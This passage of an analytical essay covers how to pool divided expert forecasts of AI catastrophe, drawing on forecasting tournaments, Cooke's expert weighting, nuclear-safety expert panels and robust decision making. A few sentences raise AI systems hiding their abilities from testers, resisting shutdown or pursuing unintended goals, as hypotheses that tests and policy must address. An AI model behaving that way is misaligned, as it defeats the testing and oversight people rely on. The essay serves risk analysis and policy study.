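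Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this problem is general. Any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. A planner with past results can correct for this by extremising, but the right amount depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If both forecasters had read the same instrument, 80% would have been correct, and extremising it to 94% would have made the forecast worse.

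The right amount of adjustment also varies by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate what power the odds should be raised to. For political contracts about a week before they resolved, the power was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in the last hour, it was 0.69, so prices were already too extreme and 70 cents corresponded to about 64%. Across subjects, the power averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

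Extrapolating that trend to forecasts about 2100 would be a mistake. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the data contain nothing comparable to a forecast of 0.12%. Extremising also assumes a neutral point, normally 50%. With that neutral point, squaring the odds of the two camps' arithmetic mean turns 10.06% into 1.2%, and squaring the odds of their 1.7% geometric pool gives 0.03%, the same as multiplying the camps' odds. But if everyone started from a prior of 1%, then 10.06% already reflects evidence for catastrophe, and doubling the strength of that evidence raises it to 55%. Since the camps disagree about priors and have shared most of their evidence, there is little reason to extremise their average.

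### Which average, and whose forecasts

The tournaments don't show whether arithmetic or geometric averaging is better for small probabilities. Satopää and colleagues tested a formula that combined a geometric mean with a fitted power, so its success can't be credited to geometric averaging alone. The two methods also give similar answers for mid-range probabilities, so results mostly from ordinary questions give a planner little basis for choosing between 10.1% and 1.7%.

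There is better evidence on the median. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares means and medians on questions from ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting ability:

| Group | Brier score of the mean | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| General public | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |

Using the median instead of the mean improved the public's score by about 9% and the superforecasters' by about 1%, probably because the public gave more extreme answers, which affect the mean more than the median. But the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice between mean and median, since even the superforecasters' mean scored much better than the public's median.

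Adding more forecasters can also make a crowd less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind, so the other 264 evidently added more error than they cancelled.

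This suggests giving more weight to people with good records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that could one day do this weighting, including one that combines several models' forecasts and has another model review the reasoning. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still need to learn how far AI models' forecasting success carries over to less conventional questions, a doubt that also applies to human superforecasters.

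### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed method of weighting experts by their record is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain how it works:

1. The experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true values, or will learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and likewise for 50% and 95%.
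2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. The score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.
3. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's distributions are narrower.
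4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score, and then pools the experts' distributions linearly.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. The first has one true value below the stated range, one above it and four in each of the two middle intervals, which gives a statistical accuracy score of 0.83. The second gives narrow ranges and has three true values below, three above and two in each middle interval, which gives a score of 0.0018. Even if the second expert is twice as informative, the first gets about 230 times the weight. Statistical accuracy dominates the weighting because it can vary by orders of magnitude, while informativeness changes slowly.

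Such differences are common. Among 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, only 140 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the usual threshold in a significance test. An equal-weight average would have included the other 390 too.

Cooke and Goossens report on 45 panels, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In 27, the performance-weighted pool had a better combined score than both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert. In another 15, the method gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights did best in only one panel. These results make the method look better than it is, though, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them.

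Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage of performance weights might not hold on new questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this on 33 later studies, using 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies because they gave narrower distributions, although equal weights had better statistical accuracy. An engineer who needs a usable range may accept that trade, but someone planning for a catastrophe may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the true value.

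The weights can also depend heavily on individual calibration questions. In a study of Dutch office rents, the method gave all the weight to one of five experts. For eight of the sixteen calibration questions, leaving out just that question changed the pooled forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another.

### How forecasts about AI have scored

The XPT's resolved questions allow a rough comparison of superforecasters and domain experts. Over all 38, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. On AI, both expected too little. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

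| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every AI row in the table, but worse on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were further off. One explanation is that experts expect faster change in whatever field they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

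Later forecasts about AI have mostly been too low again. LEAP's forecasts have not been fully scored yet, but Todd, a panellist, compared several of them with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Todd points to an AI solution to one of these problems that OpenAI published in September 2026.

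Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters now expect that by 2028 AI will complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, two years earlier than the experts do. Even so, both groups expected AI to manage tasks of only about three and a half hours at that reliability by the end of 2026. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

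Some people who worry about AI have made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked its numerical predictions and found that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised this figure to about 75%. The actual speed of AI progress has therefore fallen between a fast forecast and several slow ones, which is when averaging works best. An average of the XPT experts' and superforecasters' forecasts wouldn't have had this advantage, because both groups' forecasts were too low.

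No group overestimated the pace of progress on everything. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Can scores weight the AI camps?

A planner could treat the experts and superforecasters in the XPT as two rival models and use the four AI results to judge between them. The experts gave those results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, and a planner who began with equal confidence in both groups should become 98% confident in the experts. But the four results largely reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. If the planner counted them as a single result of average strength, that confidence would rise only to 74%.

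Weighting the groups unequally changes the estimated risk less than one might expect. A linear pool of their extinction estimates, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the other group, is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% with a weight of 74% on the experts and 3.0% with 98%. If the evidence favours the more worried group, moving from equal weights can at most double the pooled estimate. Evidence for the less worried group could reduce it by a much larger factor.

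The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on all 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would barely change the average estimate. This was a weak test, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from cautious ones.

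Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. Respondents who expected machines able to do every human job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Most respondents were worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

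The same survey suggests that success in forecasting benchmarks is only partly relevant to forecasting catastrophe. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), but the forecasters did worse on what AI would do in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance to OpenAI raising its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters can predict a test score mostly by extending a curve, but to predict a catastrophe they must also judge how people will use AI and how governments will respond.

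In the 2023 study, the gap between the camps came from four questions, and benchmarks are mainly evidence about the first, how soon AI will far surpass humans. In the simplified version where catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, the sceptics gave each a chance of about 19% and the concerned camp 67%. If fast progress persuaded the sceptics to adopt 67% for the first step, their overall estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.43%, and the concerned camp's would still be about 46 times higher. Even if the sceptics were entirely wrong about benchmarks, their view on whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals could still be correct.

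Cooke and Goossens's method requires the planner to judge that performance on the calibration questions is relevant to the quantities of interest. Where no suitable questions exist, they recommend not weighting experts by performance. The analyst can then report the range of opinion in the field, or give each group of stakeholders equal weight as a political settlement. Better calibration questions for AI would cover how often safety training fails in new situations, or how quickly regulators act after an accident. The camps would need to agree on the questions in advance, because otherwise each will find reasons to dismiss the ones it gets wrong.

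The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A planner who starts with equal confidence in the two groups should become 90% confident in the experts' model of AI progress if it happens, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters if it doesn't.

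## What happened when other fields averaged divided experts?

Forecasting tournaments mostly cover events that people can score within a few years, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. It has done this by averaging the answers of expert panels, at least one of which was even more divided than the AI camps. Researchers later declared that panel's dispute resolved. In another case, the NRC ended up with several averages and did not recommend any single one for every use.

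### Would the steel wall hold?

In the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the risk of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, in a study usually called NUREG-1150. The NRC used expert panels where data were lacking. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe how the organisers chose experts with diverse opinions and trained them to give probabilities. The experts then prepared their own analyses and discussed them before giving their probabilities.

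One panel considered the Peach Bottom plant, which has a Mark I containment, a type of structure meant to keep radioactive material inside after an accident. If melted fuel broke through the bottom of the reactor vessel, it could flow through a doorway, spread across a concrete floor and reach the containment's steel shell, or liner.

According to NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the study, specialists generally agreed that the steel would fail at 1,100 to 1,300 kelvin (roughly 830 to 1,030°C). They disagreed about whether the spread of debris toward it depended mainly on how easily the molten mixture flows or on how quickly it loses heat. Calculations could give very different answers depending on the model. NRC noted elsewhere that one heat-transfer model predicted that the debris would not melt through the liner.

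Each of the panel's six experts considered 48 cases, which combined three rates of flow from the vessel with two settings for each of four other conditions, such as whether water covered the floor. In most cases the experts gave probabilities very close to zero or one, with at least one expert at each extreme. The NRC weighted the experts equally rather than by past performance, and the averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.87.

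The answers for a slow flow of debris show what those averages conceal:

| Probability that the liner fails | Dry floor | Water on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0 | 0 |
| One expert | 1 | 0 |
| Two experts | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Three experts thought there was no risk to begin with, two thought water would make no difference, and one thought it would save the liner. None of them believed that water cuts the risk by a third, which is what someone who saw only the averages would conclude. The NRC itself warned that the average could mislead in this way.

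This mattered for policy because NRC staff evaluated an alternative water supply as one of the improvements to Mark I containments, under a plan they issued in December 1987. If each expert was equally likely to be right, the expected benefit of water in this case was 17 percentage points. But water would either save the liner or do nothing for it, and further research might show which.

The pooled forecast for the dry floor was also no better than a 50% guess from someone who knew nothing about nuclear reactors. Both would get a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the truth was.

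Geometric pooling would have been worse than linear pooling. If some experts say 0% and others say 100%, the formula gives both outcomes a value of zero, and no rescaling can make them add up to 100%. If the experts soften their answers slightly, the result depends on how much each side softens. With three experts at 99% and three at 0.01%, the geometric pool is about 9%, while the linear pool is close to 50%.

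### What the NRC did with the average

The NRC avoided one mistake that averaging can cause, which is to simulate a liner with a 30% chance of failing as if it were 30% failed. Its analysts ran their accident model many times, and in each run the liner either failed or held. If the pooled probability of failure for a particular sequence of events was 0.3, the liner failed in 30% of the runs. The model therefore worked out the consequences of each outcome separately, and the analysts averaged them only at the end.

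This also let them measure how much the dispute mattered. Across all the core-damage accidents they considered at Peach Bottom, the average probability of an early containment failure was 0.56. When they assumed that the liner could not melt through, it fell to 0.20. About half the panel thought the liner would not fail, yet accidents in which it failed contributed about 70% of the estimated risk of later cancer deaths and 60% of the risk of early deaths.

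One purpose of the appendix was to find the gaps in knowledge that contributed most to the uncertainty about risk, so that research could focus on them. The analysts could run the liner test on pooled figures by setting one probability to zero, but only the experts' separate answers show that some of them gave zero as their estimate. For earthquakes, the NRC printed separate hazard curves for Peach Bottom from research programmes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, so readers could compare them.

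### How researchers broke up the question

In *The probability of Mark-1 liner failure*, researchers led by the engineer Theo Theofanous proposed dividing the question into physical components that different teams could estimate independently, rather than trying to find a better average. They gathered the earlier work, asked most of the people whose work they had used to comment, and published the comments and their own replies together with the full study, NUREG/CR-5423. They hoped that other teams would then produce their own estimates of the components, leading to "convergence and closure".

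In *The Probability of Liner Failure in a Mark-I Containment, Part I*, Theofanous, Yan and Eltawila (1993) followed the debris through the physical events that would bring it into contact with the liner. Companion papers covered how the melt leaves the vessel and spreads, and how it reacts with concrete and attacks the steel. A probabilistic framework joined the steps. Where the right physical model was uncertain, the framework allowed for qualitatively different scenarios, but the physics had to be consistent within each one. This addressed a weakness of the earlier panel, whose members had often relied on incompatible accounts of the physics.

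The method also changed what experts contributed. Experts on the NUREG-1150 panel gave final sets of probabilities, which the analysts averaged. Under the new method, reviewers examined a complete argument and could object to a particular step. An objection to the assumed temperature of the debris, for example, could lead to a new calculation, whereas an expert who assigns a probability of zero when a colleague assigns one can only lower the average.

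A follow-up in 1993, *The probability of Mark-I containment failure by melt-attack of the liner*, added four independent evaluations from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the engineering firm ANATECH. It concluded that the results had converged enough to consider the issue resolved.

That is an impressive change from a panel split between zero and one, but it is not a confirmed prediction. The four teams evaluated different parts of the physics, so the overall answer depended on the framework that joined them, and no actual meltdown had tested that answer. Still, the research gave people who disagreed something specific to examine, which another round of voting would not have done.

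Breaking a question into steps helps most when the disagreement is concentrated in one or two of them. If two engineers agree on everything except how fast the debris cools, an experiment on cooling could move one engineer's probability from zero to one. The AI camps' disagreement seems to be spread over several steps, some of which concern what governments will do, so no single experiment is likely to settle it.

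### When the risk moved but the dispute remained

Research can change a risk estimate a great deal without settling the question that divided the experts. In direct containment heating, a reactor vessel fails while its contents are still at high pressure, and molten fuel may spray out and rapidly heat the air in the containment. This effect accounted for about 80% of the average risk of early deaths from accidents at the Surry plant in Virginia in the first draft of NUREG-1150, published in 1987, but only about 17% in the final version.

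The experts were nearly as worried about the heating itself as before, and still found it credible that it could threaten a containment like Surry's. But research between the two versions had persuaded them that the vessel would probably lose pressure before it failed, because other parts of the cooling system would break first. In one kind of accident with a complete loss of electrical power, the vessel stayed at high pressure about 66% of the time in the draft, but lost at least some of its pressure 97% of the time in the final version. The final version also allowed for the power coming back, which happened in 60% of cases and stopped the accident in 90% of those, so a little over half of these accidents ended before the vessel failed.

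At another plant, Sequoyah in Tennessee, the same effect went from a very minor part of the risk to a significant one. The analysts had realized that burning hydrogen could make the heating worse there and that molten material might strike the containment directly.

The reassuring new percentages for Surry were also less secure than they appear. The NRC acknowledged that they depended heavily on computer predictions that no experiment had validated. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 provided some evidence against those predictions, since the core suffered considerable damage at high pressure but the hot pipes didn't come close to failing. An average can therefore move a long way because all the experts have accepted the same new model, whether or not the model is right.

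Pilch, Allen and Klamerus (1996), in *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants*, counted the issue as resolved if the probability of containment failure in such an accident was below 10%. Under this rule, an expert who estimates 5% and one who estimates 0.01% can agree that the issue is resolved, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 500. The AI camps have no agreed threshold. A threshold for extinction would presumably be much lower than 10%, and the camps' estimates might well fall on opposite sides of it.

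### Twelve experts on broken pipes

The choice between arithmetic and geometric averaging became a practical problem when the NRC reconsidered its rules on emergency cooling. A reactor's emergency cooling system must be able to handle a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries the reactor's cooling water. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, so the NRC considered basing the requirement on a smaller one. To choose the size, it needed to know how often pipes of each size would break, but no large pipe had ever broken.

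NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) reports the judgements of twelve experts. The organisers asked them for ratios to well-defined base cases, because people find it hard to judge tiny probabilities directly. The experts mostly agreed about the causes, and almost all regarded welds as likely places for a failure. But their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, and they disagreed more about larger breaks.

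The NRC used the geometric mean for its main estimates. It then tested how the results changed with other assumptions, such as the shape of the experts' distributions and how overconfident they were. The averaging method made the biggest difference. Taking the arithmetic mean, or pooling the experts' whole distributions linearly, gave significantly higher average frequencies.

Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, defended the geometric mean with an example. Five experts put the frequency of an accident at about one in a million, and a sixth gives a very different figure. The two averages, in accidents per million, are:

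| Sixth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

When five of six experts roughly agree, the geometric mean stays closer to their estimates if the sixth is high, and the arithmetic mean stays closer if the sixth is low. Most of the outliers on the NRC's panel were high, so Brothers favoured the geometric mean. Brothers argued that one person shouldn't dominate a group's answer and that a needlessly high estimate would waste money on safety measures. The experts might also not be equally qualified on every question.

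This defence is sensible if the aim is to report what most of the panel thinks, but weaker if the aim is to estimate the risk, because it depends on the outlier probably being wrong. In the first row of the table, a regulator who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should expect 17.5 accidents per million, and 95% of that figure comes from the sixth expert. To get 2.2 from a linear pool, the regulator would have to give the sixth expert only about a 1% chance of being right. That may be reasonable if the expert misunderstood the question, but it is a harsh judgement on a qualified person whom the organisers chose for the panel. It would be better to ask the sixth expert for reasons than to rely on a formula.

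Brothers accepted that no averaging method is right in all circumstances, and the NRC took a similar view. It declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose and told users to consider what they needed the estimates for. When its staff chose break sizes for a proposed new rule, they looked at all the alternative results as well as the main estimates. The NRC admitted that this approach made more work for users, but it stopped them from mistaking an effect of the chosen formula for a finding about pipes.

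The NRC could accept several averages partly because it was choosing a pipe size and could add a safety margin. Its main estimates for one common type of reactor were 16 breaks per million reactor-years for openings larger than 3 inches, 1.6 for those larger than 7 inches and 0.2 for those larger than 14 inches. Suppose the regulator wants breaks larger than the chosen size to happen less than ten times per million reactor-years. Under the main estimates, that size would be between 3 and 7 inches. If another average made every figure ten times higher, it would be between 7 and 14 inches. A cautious regulator could choose 14 inches, which satisfies both sets of estimates. AI policy has some adjustable choices like this, such as how much testing to require, but a decision on whether to halt development offers much less room for a margin.

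The experts' estimates for small breaks could be compared with the historical record. For one type of reactor, the panel's average was 6.5 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years, while reported events implied a rate of 5.5. For the other type, the panel's figure was about twice the historical rate, partly because the experts expected a kind of corrosion to cause more cracks. The comparison is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, since many of the experts had started their estimates from operating experience. It also doesn't show which average is right for large breaks, where the averaging methods differ most and there are no events to count.

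### Optimists and pessimists under the ice

*On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) examines forecasts for Nereid-UI, a vehicle that explores beneath sea ice and glaciers. Five experts estimated the probabilities of 113 kinds of failure before anyone had operational data on the vehicle. For each failure, Brito and Chang sorted the estimates into an optimistic and a pessimistic group and averaged each group. For a five-hour mission, the optimistic model gave an 18% chance of losing the vehicle and the pessimistic model gave 45%.

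The vehicle then made 16 missions, 15 of which succeeded. The optimistic model had predicted about 13 successes and the pessimistic model about 9, so the optimistic model was closer. Brito and Chang concluded that the pessimists had been more reliable because they made a mistake in their statistical test. They calculated the probability of getting exactly 15 successes (0.38), multiplied it by 16, and used the answer, 6, as the observed number of successes instead of 15.

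With the real count, the result had a probability of 14.5% under the optimistic model and 0.09% under the pessimistic one. A planner who began equally confident in both models should now be more than 99% confident in the optimistic one. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because several missions were brief tests that both groups would have expected to go well. The models also didn't represent two fixed camps, since one expert was pessimistic about the thrusters and optimistic about the depth sensor. But after 16 missions, it was no longer reasonable to give the two models equal weight.

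Experts assessing an earlier vehicle, Autosub3, disagreed partly because a question was vague. They were asked whether the vehicle would be lost if its internal network failed near a coast. Some imagined it drifting onto a beach, where people could recover it, and others imagined it hitting rocks. An average of their answers would have depended on how many experts imagined a beach. Asking about beaches and rocks separately would have removed that part of the disagreement without any new evidence.

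The people responsible for Autosub3 received the optimistic and pessimistic estimates separately. They still had to choose between them, and the optimistic model informed their decisions to send the vehicle to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013. For one scenario under the Pine Island Glacier, the two models gave a 33% and a 48% chance of loss. An owner who can tolerate losing a vehicle a third of the time might accept either figure, and can learn from a loss.

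### Which disputes research can settle

Researchers made progress on the liner because the question had a definite physical answer once they specified the conditions, and because different teams could study parts of it without waiting for an accident. The experts' complete disagreement at the start didn't prevent this, since estimates of zero and one are strong claims, which are easier to refute than a cautious 40%. The pipe experts agreed much more about causes, but they had to estimate the rate of an event too rare to observe, and research on cracks and welds can only narrow that estimate indirectly.

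Experiments don't always lead experts to agree, even on physical questions. When the NRC asked three engineers how the containment at Sequoyah might fail under pressure, two cited scale-model tests to suggest that a large hatch could distort and leak. One expected this at 65 to 70 pounds per square inch, while the other thought it unlikely below 120, when the steel shell would probably have ruptured anyway. The third ruled out such a leak. The engineers still had to judge how well a small model represented a full-sized building.

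AI researchers face a harder version of that problem. They can test whether today's systems resist shutdown or pursue unintended goals, and independent teams can repeat the tests. Such results could do for some parts of the AI dispute what the four evaluations did for the liner. But Peach Bottom's concrete floor stayed the same throughout the research, while AI companies replace their systems every few months, so a result may not apply to the next model. The NRC's pipe experts also explicitly assumed that plants would keep operating much as they had in the past, whereas one of the main disagreements between the two AI camps is whether AI will keep behaving as it has so far.

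## How is a decision tested against each camp's model?

Governments will have to make some decisions about AI before anyone knows which camp is right. In robust decision making (RDM), RAND's method for such situations, analysts start with a policy, work out the conditions under which it would fail, and only then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

In *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) contrast robust decision making (RDM) with a full probabilistic analysis, which begins by combining the best scientific information into a single set of probability distributions. RDM begins by finding the scenarios in which early investment against extreme sea-level rise would pass a cost-benefit test. The analysts then gather scientific evidence of varying strength to help decision makers judge whether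 those scenarios are likely enough to justify the investment.

The same order could help with the AI camps. They may disagree about how likely a dangerous AI system is to hide its abilities from testers, but they can agree that relying on tests would fail if one did.

### The steps of an RDM study

An RDM study has six steps, and analysts often go back and repeat some of them:

1. Frame the decision. The people involved set out what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they are uncertain about. Analysts connect these in a model, usually a computer simulation.
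2. Propose policies, often starting with those already under public debate.
3. Run each policy over many futures. A future is one combination of values for everything that is uncertain.
4. Find the conditions under which a policy fails. Analysts call this scenario discovery.
5. Revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and run it again.
6. Compare the trade-offs between the best policies, so that the people responsible can choose.

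The number of futures can be large. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which a search algorithm picked 1,611 futures to represent a far larger set of possible combinations. For AI, one future might combine fast progress, systems that rarely develop dangerous goals, and slow regulators. The set would include both camps' models and many mixtures of the two, which is useful because many experts hold views in between.

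Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains scenario discovery with a water plan for part of California. The analysts sampled 500 combinations of 16 uncertain inputs, such as population growth. They counted the plan as a failure in any future where one of 23 alternatives beat it on cost by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for a few simple sets of input ranges that contained most of the failures. It found two sets, which used only three of the inputs and contained 75% of the failures. In one, the region had built too much supply, and in the other, which the analysts named "Rapid Growth", it had built too little.

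These scenarios are only rough summaries. The plan succeeded in 39% of the runs inside the "Rapid Growth" range, and a quarter of the failures lay outside both ranges. Analysts accept this imprecision because two simple scenarios are far easier to think about than 16 inputs at once. With these scenarios, experts also need to give probabilities only for the conditions that would make the plan fail.

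Analysts revising a policy often make it adaptive by adding something to monitor and an action to take if it crosses a set level. In one of Helgeson's examples, planners at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport might raise landing fees for dirtier planes if emissions from aircraft using the airport grew by more than 10%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to keep options open. It advises the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

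### An invented example

The following example has only two models and three policies, so it is much simpler than a real RDM study. The 20% and 0.12% come from the 2023 study, and all the other numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units. If nobody acts, its chance is 20% under the model of camp A, the concerned group, and 0.12% under the model of camp B, the sceptics. A government has three options:

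- Do nothing.
- Restrict AI development now. This costs 5 and removes 75% of the risk.
- Monitor and be ready. This costs 1. An alarm sounds with a probability of 80% under A's model and 10% under B's, and triggers a late restriction that costs 5 and removes 70% of the risk.

For simplicity, assume that within each model the alarm is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is on the way. Under A's model, monitoring then costs 1 plus an expected 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the late restriction. It removes 0.8 × 70% = 56% of the risk, which leaves an 8.8% chance of losing 100. The total expected loss is 1 + 4 + 8.8 = 13.8. The other figures follow in the same way:

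| Policy | Expected loss under A | Expected loss under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0.12 | 10 | 0 |
| Restrict now | 10 | 5.03 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Monitor and be ready | 13.8 | 1.61 | 3.8 | 1.49 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the same future. Here each camp's model counts as one future. Under A's model, doing nothing loses 20 and restricting loses 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 10.

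Restricting now is better than doing nothing if the chance of catastrophe is above 6.7%. It is therefore the better choice under the linear pool of 10.06%, but not under the geometric pool of 1.7%.

Neither pooled number is enough to value monitoring, because the alarm's usefulness depends on how often it sounds, which differs between the two models. Averaging the alarm's probabilities as well would repeat the mistake of pooling each input separately. Monitoring would then appear to lose 10.14, slightly more than doing nothing, although its average loss under the two models is only 7.7.

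### Decision rules without agreed probabilities

Maximin is the simplest rule that needs no weights on the two models. It selects the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. That loss is 20 for doing nothing, 10 for restricting and 13.8 for monitoring, so maximin selects restricting.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 10, 4.91 and 3.8, so the choice is monitoring. Monitoring isn't the best policy under either model, but it falls short of the best by at most 3.8.

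Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimax regret. Suppose every policy does badly in one future because of a disaster. Maximin picks the policy that does least badly there, even if the differences are tiny and that policy does much worse than the others in every other future. Minimax regret gives the disaster future little weight, because the choice of policy makes little difference there.

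Regret also counts mistakes in both directions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of a wrong decision on a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If a government wrongly refuses to sign, the result is human extinction. If it wrongly halts development, it loses economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Maximin would count only the first mistake, since nothing else on the list is as bad.

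Ignoring probabilities can add surprisingly little to the average loss. Anderson and Zachary considered problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, whose losses they drew at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst loss gave an average loss of 0.343, while minimax regret gave 0.329. Someone who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the expected loss would have averaged 0.325. Minimax regret would do worse if one scenario were much likelier than the other, because it would still treat them alike.

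A third rule, robust satisficing, comes closest to the usual advice in RDM. Satisficing means accepting an option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one. Robust satisficing chooses the policy that meets the standard over the widest range of futures. Suppose the standard is a chance of catastrophe below 10%. Doing nothing fails under A's model, but restricting leaves a risk of 5% and monitoring leaves 8.8%, so both meet the standard under both models. If the standard were 6%, only restricting would meet it under both models.

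The three rules can therefore give different answers, and a government may have trouble agreeing on one. A small pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this might matter less than it seems. The researchers rated capabilities governments might need in scenarios of AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks, loss of control, and concentration of power, then ranked them under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing the deployment of AI systems. The researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they treat the ranking as tentative. If a larger study confirms it, governments could start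 on some preparations before settling how cautious to be.

### How sure must the government be?

A planner can find break-even weights for these three policies, as in the food reserve example. Let w be the planner's weight on A's model. The expected losses are:

- do nothing: 0.12 + 19.88w
- restrict now: 5.03 + 4.97w
- monitor and be ready: 1.61 + 12.19w

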